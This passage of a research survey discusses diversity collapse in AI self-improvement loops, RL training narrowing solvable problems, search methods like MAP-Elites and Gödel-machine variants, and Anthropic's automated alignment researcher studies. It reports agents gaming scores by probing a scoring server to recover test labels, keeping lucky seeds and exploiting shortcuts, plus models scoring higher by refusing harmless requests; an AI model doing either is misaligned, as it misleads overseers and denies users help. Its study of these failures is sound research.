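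Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models' answers look more alike than answers with different ideas would, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Neither study has a human baseline, so it isn't clear that people's answers would be more varied.

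When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The other comparisons were spread over dozens of images, and many came from answers that listed several. Rewording the prompt made the most common idea less dominant but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

This pattern of one favourite and many rare alternatives makes it hard for an improvement loop to develop the alternatives. An idea that appears in 2% of proposals has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 proposals. If it does, it will probably appear only once or twice, untuned, among dozens of versions of the favourite, and selection may remove it before it can be improved.

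The loss of diversity is smaller for research ideas. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five language models. The average distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. All the prompts asked for novelty, and the design whose prompt asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before" produced the least varied ideas. Mixing models helped only a little, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average.

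The agents' ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers citing those papers did (0.410). Part of this gap is expected, because people sometimes cite a paper for a minor reason. The 7.5% gap in breadth is modest, but it appeared with every agent design and model, and in 11 of 12 scientific fields.

Starting a new session for each proposal can make the repetition worse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that asking GPT-4o for one product idea in each of many separate sessions sharply reduced the variety of the ideas. This is probably because a model with no record of its earlier answers keeps giving its most probable one. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas.

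Agents may also settle on an approach before exploring enough, as they often did in pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The researchers then required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing its paper, but allowed a second agent to waive the rule. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

### When agents read one another's ideas

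Groups of agents don't necessarily supply the variety that one agent lacks. Chen, Tong and colleagues had groups of agents discuss a topic and write one research proposal, 50 times per topic. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Each discussion produced one proposal whatever the group's size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the group. Chen, Tong and colleagues nevertheless divide the number of distinct proposals by the group size and describe the resulting fall, from 1.03 to 0.47, as a loss of efficiency.

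Comparing different kinds of discussion gives better evidence. Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers reached an effective number of 8.1, while groups playing experts from different fields reached 4.7. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9. When agents wrote down their own ideas before reading anyone else's, the discussion began with more varied ideas than usual. This suggests that reading other agents' ideas makes proposals more similar.

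Dialogue between agents doesn't always reduce diversity. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that larger groups, longer dialogues and more varied roles each made ideas more diverse.

The effect of shared information seems to depend on what agents are supposed to do with it. In the MLE-bench experiment, both versions of the agent could see descriptions of their earlier ideas. The version told to propose something different used at most two model types in its first five ideas on 40% of tasks, compared with 70% for the version told to propose something similar. Many improvement loops, including AlphaEvolve, put high-scoring earlier candidates in the prompt as material to build on, which probably encourages variations on them.

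### Reinforcement learning and the range of solvable problems

Training can narrow the range of a model's ideas before a self-improvement loop uses it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Training reinforces common correct solutions more often than rare ones, so the common ones become even more common.

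Researchers often track this with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, using the same formula as for method families. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) attributes such falls to an imbalance in which tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it.

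Some results make entropy look like a budget that training spends. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a relation fitted to earlier experiments,

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is the reward, H is the entropy, and a and b are positive constants. Under this relation the reward can never exceed b − a, which it reaches when no entropy is left. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) kept entropy near its starting level and still saw accuracy rise on a set of competition problems, beyond that of a model trained without this control. The relation therefore seems to describe a common way of training, not a fixed limit.

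High entropy can also be a bad sign. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports runs in which the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply.

A more direct measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A loop that makes many attempts and keeps the best may lose more from the drop in pass@256 than it gains from the rise in pass@1.

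In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but the base models they started from overtook them when both had many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. When given up to 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29.

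Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

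*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a training round fail 92% of the time, leaving no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the model even less likely to solve the hard one.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new solution. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some solutions that appear new may be ones the base model could already find, but rarely. The evidence seems strong that ordinary training of this kind often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and that outside help can widen it. In Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity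 in LLMs*, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Adding a few worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds, and choosing problems by difficulty, raised it by 9.8 points. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the numbers may differ for the leading models.

### Convergence and collapse

Losing diversity is harmless when the candidates have settled on the best available design. Chen, Tong and colleagues consider low diversity appropriate for physics questions with a correct answer, and warn that forcing variety there may produce false answers. Zhou similarly argues that in mathematics, concentrating on the model's usual answer is desirable when that answer is right, but harmful when the model rarely gives the right answer.

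A diversity measure can't show why agents settled on the same method. An entropy of 0.99 bits could mean that seven of nine agents each found the best method, or that one found a method that worked and six others copied it. Telling which happened requires evidence about the designs that the loop abandoned.

The most direct check is to give some of those designs as much tuning as the winner. In the house-price example, the loop's choice looks right when a tuned decision tree at 0.82 is compared with an untuned neural network at 0.74, but tuning both would show that it was wrong. The comparison should use fresh tasks and an independent check of the results, since the candidates may have converged on a way of hacking the evaluator.

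People can also restart the search from different designs. If separate runs end with different designs and clearly different scores, at least some of them got stuck. If they all reach the same design, that is some evidence that the convergence is harmless, but runs that use the same model are also biased toward the same ideas. Switching models only partly solves this, because different models' ideas also overlapped considerably in Tang and Yang's study, so some of the starting designs should come from people.

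If a mathematical construction already matches a proven upper bound, no other design can beat it, so a lack of variety does no harm. Most agent benchmarks have no proven upper bound below a perfect score, so a loop stuck at 60% could have reached the limit of its model or dropped a better design too early.

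## Methods for keeping the candidates diverse

A loop can slow the loss of diversity by storing more of its candidates, choosing parents from a wider range, or rejecting proposals that resemble what it already has. These methods usually leave fewer turns for improving the best candidate so far, because the loop uses some on other candidates.

### Archives that keep weaker candidates

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every agent that can still edit code, and favours parents with high scores and few working children. Storing old agents takes few resources, but choosing them as parents leaves fewer turns for the best agent. Suppose the archive holds one agent that solves 50% of tasks and twenty that solve 30%, and none of them has children. The best agent has a selection weight of 0.50 and each of the others has 0.119, so the loop picks the best agent only 17% of the time.

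Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first always modifies the highest-scoring agent. The second keeps only the latest agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

| Which agent the loop modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any stored agent, chosen by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

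The latest-only version ended close to the starting agent's scores of 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. Lack of variety may not be the only reason, because this version also can't undo a bad edit. The always-best version can return to an earlier agent but still scored 10.3 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot, which is better evidence that using weaker agents as parents helps.

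The 8-point difference on Polyglot amounts to four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the always-best version's 30.0% is well below the usual range. But the simpler versions seem to have run only once each, so their variation is unknown.

The comparison also wasn't made at equal cost. On SWE-bench, a run of the full system cost about $22,000 and a latest-only run about $10,000. Part of the difference probably comes from the staged testing, which stops after 10 tasks for children that can't edit code. Only 32.5% of children in the latest-only version could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

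Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison between keeping an archive and keeping only the latest agent, with five runs of each version, using the system whose agents can rewrite their own improvement procedure. After 100 turns, the median test score for predicting which papers a conference accepted was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it. For designing robot rewards, the median was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). If the test compared five pairs of runs, p could fall below 0.05 only with a one-sided test and a higher score for the archive version in every pair.

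These gaps probably exaggerate the value of variety. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. An agent that failed a short first check in either domain scored zero on all remaining tasks in both. Without an archive, an agent that fails this way becomes the parent of all later agents. Much of the archive's benefit may therefore come from having a backup, as with the Atari programs that improved mainly because the loop restored the old version after a rejected change.

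An archive of this kind also doesn't check whether its agents differ. If it held twenty near-copies of an agent that solves 50% of tasks and one unusual agent that solves 30%, the unusual agent would get about 1% of the turns.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a good candidate of each kind instead of a single best one. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). People choose a few features that describe a candidate and divide each feature into ranges, which produces a grid. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. As laid out in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), the basic loop is short:

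1. Pick a stored candidate at random as the parent.
2. Change it to make a new candidate.
3. Score the new candidate and measure its features to find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the candidate there. Otherwise, discard it.

In the house-price example, a loop that kept only the highest scorer discarded a neural network that could have reached 0.88 with tuning. Suppose the loop instead uses a grid with two features, the type of model and whether training is fast or slow, and tries four new candidates.

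| Cell | Stored score | New candidates | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, fast | 0.80 | 0.82 and 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Decision tree, slow | empty | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Neural network, fast | empty | none | empty |
| Neural network, slow | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Candidates compete only within their own cell, so the loop discards the tree that scored 0.79 and keeps the neural network that scored 0.77. Three cells are now full, so the neural network gets a third of the turns and can keep improving.

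The usual measure of progress, the QD-score, is the sum of all the stored scores. Here it rises from 1.54 to 2.37. *GAE* (2026) points out that it can never fall, since a new candidate replaces the one in a cell only if it scores higher. When tests are noisy, this holds only for the measured scores. Each cell favors candidates with lucky scores, so the winner's curse applies in every cell. The QD-score also rises when mediocre candidates fill empty cells, so people still need to track the best score separately.

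*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested MAP-Elites in a search for programs that solve mathematical problems such as packing shapes. It compared a regular grid, a fixed number of irregular cells, and a plain population that admits any program better than its worst member. The paper concludes that MAP-Elites was necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and that the irregular cells worked best. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells in a regular grid, so three features with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells. Fixing the number of cells avoids this growth. These problems have exact scores, so the result may not carry over to agents with noisy and expensive tests.

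MAP-Elites protects only the differences that its features measure. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, uses as features the length of a program's code and its edit distance from the other programs (the number of character changes needed to turn one into another). Both describe the program's text rather than what it does, so long comments could move a program to a new cell, and two programs based on different ideas could share one. If the house-price grid had used code length and the first two programs had both been short, the neural network would have lost to the decision tree immediately. Edit distance also depends on which other programs exist at the time, so the same program could belong in different cells early and late in a run.

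For agents, better features might be the number of model calls per task or the kinds of task an agent solves. People can check a feature by comparing agents from different cells. If the agents succeed and fail on the same tasks, the feature is probably not separating useful designs.

### Separate populations

A loop can also divide its candidates into separate populations, called islands. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve and an open-source system called OpenEvolve do this. Each island stores its own candidates, picks parents from among them and runs its own search. From time to time, high-scoring candidates move to other islands. The aim is to let several approaches develop in parallel while sharing good discoveries.

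In the earlier copying example, the best candidate's line took over a population of 100 in about nine generations. If the same population is split into five islands of 20, a different line takes over each one in about seven generations, so five lines survive instead of one.

Migration can undo this. If five islands form a ring and each sends its best candidate to both neighbours, the best candidate overall reaches every island after two migrations and can then displace the other candidates. Frequent migration makes the islands behave more like one population, but if it is rare, some islands keep developing designs that another island has already surpassed.

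Existing systems differ in which candidates they move between islands. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses five islands by default and sends each island's best program to neighbouring islands. RankEvolve moves a fixed share of the top programs and lets each program migrate only once. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) keeps each island's best program from migrating, to preserve what makes the island distinctive.

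Islands can also develop in the same direction. In ShinkaEvolve, they all start from the same program and use the same set of language models. If an idea that the models favour has an independent 80% chance of taking over each island, it has a 33% chance of taking over all five islands. Islands preserve diversity better if people give them different starting points.

### Rejecting near-duplicates

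ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid testing the same idea twice. After choosing an island at random, it works as follows:

1. Choose a parent, and show a language model that program along with some high-scoring and some random ones.
2. Have the model make a small edit, rewrite the program or combine it with another.
3. Turn the new code into an embedding and compare it with every program on the island.
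4. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, ask another model whether the program is meaningfully different, and reject it if not.
5. Run and score the programs that remain.

The filter saves money by rejecting near-duplicates before evaluation, the expensive step. If a fifth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 children had been near-duplicates, rejecting them would have saved 16 evaluations, or about $5,600 at $350 each.

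ShinkaEvolve can choose parents with a weight similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it measures scores against the median program instead of a fixed 50%. This matters when all the scores are high. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, agents that score 80% and 90% get weights of 0.95 and 0.98, so the difference in their scores barely affects which one is chosen. With a median of 85% and the same steepness, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62.

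Lange and colleagues tested these parts on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting programs by embedding similarity clearly beat accepting everything, while a second check by a model added little. Always choosing the best program as the parent worked well at first but soon levelled off, whereas results with the weighted choice kept improving. This agrees with the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison and suggests that more turns wouldn't have closed that gap. But the evidence comes from only one problem, and the discussion of the results doesn't give the size of the gains or the number of runs.

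In another comparison, proposals from a mixture of models did better than proposals from GPT-5-nano alone, and the mixture did better still when models whose edits had raised the score got more turns. The other models may have been stronger than GPT-5-nano, so this isn't clear evidence that variety helped.

A similarity filter can mistakenly accept a program that is only superficially new, such as one with renamed variables and reordered functions that still uses the same method. It can also reject a useful change that barely alters the text, such as raising a time limit from 10 seconds to 100. The second opinion might reverse that rejection, but it can't catch superficially new programs that score below 0.95, because those programs don't get a second opinion.

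ShinkaEvolve's results on ten programming contests from ALE-Bench suggest that the first mistake matters in practice. Starting from strong solutions by another agent, it raised the average score by about 2.3% over 50 generations. Most of its changes stayed close to the original algorithm, and Lange and colleagues suspect that the search overfitted to its starting point. However, it replaced the main optimisation method in one contest, so the filter doesn't rule out larger changes. Small adjustments may also have been the right choice for solutions that were already good.

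### Rating parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rates a parent by its own score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this can mislead, since an agent that does well on coding tasks may still produce poor successors. Their search pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

CMP = successes / (successes + failures)

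Suppose agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks, and its two children solved 8 of 20 and 7 of 20. Agent B solved 4 of 10, but its children solved 12 of 20 and 14 of 20. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives A a clade metaproductivity (CMP) of 20/50, or 0.40, and B a CMP of 30/50, or 0.60. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives A almost twice B's weight, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B.

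The search stores every agent with its passes and failures. It also treats creating agents and testing them as separate decisions:

1. Let N be the number of test results so far. If N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, create a new agent. Otherwise, test an existing one.
2. To create an agent, draw a random number for each stored agent from a Beta distribution based on its pooled successes and failures. The agent with the highest number modifies itself.
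3. To test an agent, make the same kind of draw from each agent's own results, and give the winner one more task.

This kind of draw, called Thompson sampling, gives little-tested agents a chance. A new agent that has solved 3 of 5 tasks would draw a higher number than B nearly half the time, because five results leave its true ability very uncertain. As the budget runs out, the search narrows the distributions, so the leading agents draw the highest number more often.

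CMP protects a mediocre agent only after its descendants have done well. An agent without children is judged only on its own results, so an unfinished design still needs luck to get its first child. CMP also doesn't measure whether designs differ, and most of the turns can go to one successful family.

Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to act as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, under assumptions such as repeatable tests and proofs that use no resources. The proof defines CMP as the expected quality of the final agent chosen from the clade. The pooled success rate, however, is an average, so one excellent descendant among many poor ones can go unnoticed. The search partly corrects for this by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

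When Wang and colleagues examined finished searches, CMP predicted the best score among an agent's descendants better than the agent's own score did. With more weight given to predictions based on more test results, the correlations on SWE-bench were 0.778 for CMP and 0.285 for the agent's own score. On Polyglot they were 0.626 and 0.383. With all predictions weighted equally, the SWE-bench gap narrowed to 0.512 against 0.406. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the CMP calculation, so that the descendant's own results couldn't contribute to the prediction. CMP still had the benefit of hindsight, because it used results from descendants that didn't exist when the parent was first assessed.

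The advantage in final scores is small. The table compares the two searches after 800 task attempts each, with the same starting agent and the same language models.

| Search | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | CPU-hours (SWE-bench / Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 / 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 / 347 |

The SWE-bench scores correspond to 32 and 34 solved tasks, and the Polyglot scores are consistent with 16 and 18 solved out of 59. The standard error of the difference between two scores on 60 tasks is about 9 points, so a gap of two tasks could easily be luck. The comparison also seems to rest on one run of each search.

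The reduction in computing time is much larger, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to running tests and edits in parallel, so that neither has to wait for the other. The searches also allocate tests differently. Under the rule above, 800 results allow about 55 agents, averaging 15 results each. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives 60 tasks to every child that passes the first check, so it can try far fewer agents. Any advantage could therefore come from testing more agents rather than from CMP. A fair test would change only the rule for choosing parents and repeat each version several times.

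Testing agents so lightly tends to make them look better than they are, because easy tasks finish sooner and their results come in first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks and then do much worse, and the bias disappeared only after about 50 results.

A longer run gives better evidence that the search finds real improvements, but not that it outperforms other searches. After 8,000 attempts, its best agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 53.2%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the best agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent solved 34.8%. Iacob and colleagues consider the method more sample-efficient than the Darwin Gödel Machine's and built the Red Queen Gödel Machine on it.

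### Thin budgets and extra exploits

Spreading the search across more designs leaves fewer rounds of tuning for each. Suppose a design needs 20 rounds to reach its best score. With 80 rounds, a loop can fully tune four designs, or give ten designs eight rounds each and finish none. A grid with ten ranges for each of two features has 100 cells, so 80 candidates couldn't fill it. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations.

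This is practical when a test takes seconds, as with many mathematical programs, but not when it costs $350. Loops with expensive tests should probably use only a few broad cells or islands and concentrate on the leading designs towards the end, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. A near-duplicate filter suits a small budget better because it saves evaluations instead of requiring more.

Wider search can also find more exploits. Suppose one of ten designs contains a loophole, and each edit to that design has a 5% chance of exploiting it. A loop that makes 100 edits to one design chosen at random finds the loophole about 10% of the time. A loop that makes ten edits to each design finds it 40% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a real improvement that only one design makes possible, so the extra risk is hard to separate from the benefit. The NetHack agent may also have found its loophole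 through deeper exploration.

The effect of a hack depends on the method. In MAP-Elites, a hack with a perfect score keeps its cell permanently, because no candidate can beat it. In island models, it can migrate to other islands. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, its false successes also raise the CMP of all its ancestors. The Darwin Gödel Machine never chooses an agent with a perfect score as a parent, but a hack that scores 90% can have many children.

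The pipeline in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has a second agent review programs and reject those that exploit the evaluator. Such a reviewer will miss some hacks. If people discover one later, a full archive lets them delete the candidate that contains it, along with its descendants, and continue from an earlier version. They can't do this with a loop that stores only its latest agent.

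## Anthropic's automated researchers, where all three problems appeared

In two studies from 2026, teams of AI agents did alignment research for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In each study, the agents worked for days to raise a numerical score. They scored far above the human baselines, but some cheated, many teams settled on the same few methods, and some of the highest scores came from models nobody would want to use.

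### A strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model (the teacher) labels training examples for a stronger one (the student). Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is for the student to outperform the teacher instead of copying its mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main task, the student read two replies from a chat assistant and predicted which one people preferred.

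The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. In the example, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

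Each agent worked in its own sandbox and shared findings and code with the others. It sent its predictions for the test examples to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Some methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher had labelled most confidently, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and scored a PGR of 0.68.

The comparison with people favours the agents, because the agents could invent new methods and submit predictions as often as they liked. The 0.97 is also the best of many scores on the same test examples, so the winner's curse probably inflated it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods.

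### Assigned starting directions

Each of the nine agents began with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. A second team of nine, given no directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and found that entropy, which measures how evenly the ideas were spread across families, collapsed only in the undirected team. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still reached almost three times the human baseline, which puts its PGR just under 0.69.

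The lead of nearly 0.3 comes from comparing just one team in each setting. The nine agents in a team don't count as separate trials, because they shared their findings and one early discovery could help them all. If directions made no difference, the directed team would still have had a 50% chance of finishing ahead. Judging whether the lead is large would require knowing how much the results of two teams with identical instructions differ.

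Vague directions also seemed to work better than detailed ones. In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many again involved self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. A fixed workflow also hurt, because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea.

Wen and colleagues also considered an evolutionary search that picks and mutates ideas according to their PGR. Such a search can keep exploring unpopular directions, but its only feedback is the score. If a promising idea fails because of one bad training setting, the search may abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the training log and fix the setting. These observations come from informal runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale.

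### Hacks and limits on submissions

Wen and colleagues had prepared two more tasks, in which the student judges whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. The agents found shortcuts in both. The most common answer to a mathematical problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On the coding task, agents grouped programs by the language model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct. They also ran programs against their own tests. These tricks predict the labels well but don't help a strong model learn from a weak teacher.

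The shortcuts also worked on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation, because those problems contained the same patterns. The team therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to hack.

Other hacks used the scoring server. Agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. In an extreme case, they used that model to train the next generation. Some also changed their answers on the few test examples they were least sure about and worked out the correct labels from how the score changed.

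PGR magnifies small gains in accuracy. In the earlier example, the gap is 20 percentage points, so each extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 seeds will score about 2.5 points above the average, which adds 0.13. Recovering five labels in a test set of 1,000 would add at most 0.025. Choosing lucky seeds could therefore distort the score more than recovering labels, even though it sounds more innocent.

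Anthropic says its human researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was severe, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. This is probably because recovering a few labels takes only a few submissions, and exploiting a dataset shortcut may take just one. Honest research depends more on feedback than these hacks do, and ten submissions in 800 hours would give a team only one score for every 80 hours of work.

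### Mixed transfer to other tasks

To test whether the agents' methods generalized, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could tune the settings but not change the methods. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

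Neither lucky seeds nor labels recovered from the chat data could have produced the 0.94, so it is good evidence that most of the best method's gain on the chat task was real.

In a trial at production scale, the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. In the trial, those preferences were too weak to correct much, and the researchers tried only one simple way of measuring them. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a large model.

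### Ten alignment failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents a broader set of goals. The agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one behaviour at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each method could train a small open-weight model for about half an hour.

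Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what percentage of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 10% of the gaps scores 31%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. If a method leaves any benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

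The study also had stronger protections against cheating. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't change their answers to individual test examples. A monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model. The operating system blocked the agents from reading an additional hidden benchmark.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods improved almost every result in Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because the search did not use Petri to choose these methods.

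Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours per proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the failures, no human proposal both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. Because the score drops to zero so easily, having only one attempt was a severe disadvantage, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

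### Gains that the score should not have rewarded

Using several benchmarks mattered because methods optimised against only one often did little on others. The study's original report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes a team that optimised against a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model processes. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4% on three others the team had not seen. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised against a different benchmark, and the winning methods showed almost no average improvement on benchmarks their teams had not seen.

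A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues saw this when twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten kinds of harm at once, using Petri to score the results. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 out of 100 but failed a check for refusing harmless requests, so without that check the loop would have chosen a much less helpful model. The best submission to pass every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the refusal check.

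Even the winner only just passed the check for unnecessary refusals. The check rejected a model if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024, and the winner's lower end was 1.024. This is to be expected when refusing more raises the score, because selection then favours candidates that use all the tolerance a check allows.

The checks on general ability in the main runs had a similar weakness. They rejected a method only if its confidence interval on a benchmark fell entirely below the untrained model's. On the instruction-following benchmark, which used 200 prompts, a fall of up to about 11 points could always pass. Scores on this benchmark fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be noise, but all ten are unlikely to be, even though the ten runs share only five starting models. The original report's abstract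 describes the methods as "preserving general capability", which the revised version changes to "largely preserving".

The last experiment was closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. However, the loop used the same Petri audit to choose the winner and to measure it, so the 65% may be too high. The audit also covers only ten kinds of failure, while production training must address many more.

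### Cheating in the August study

After each run, a monitor read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%. The categories overlap:

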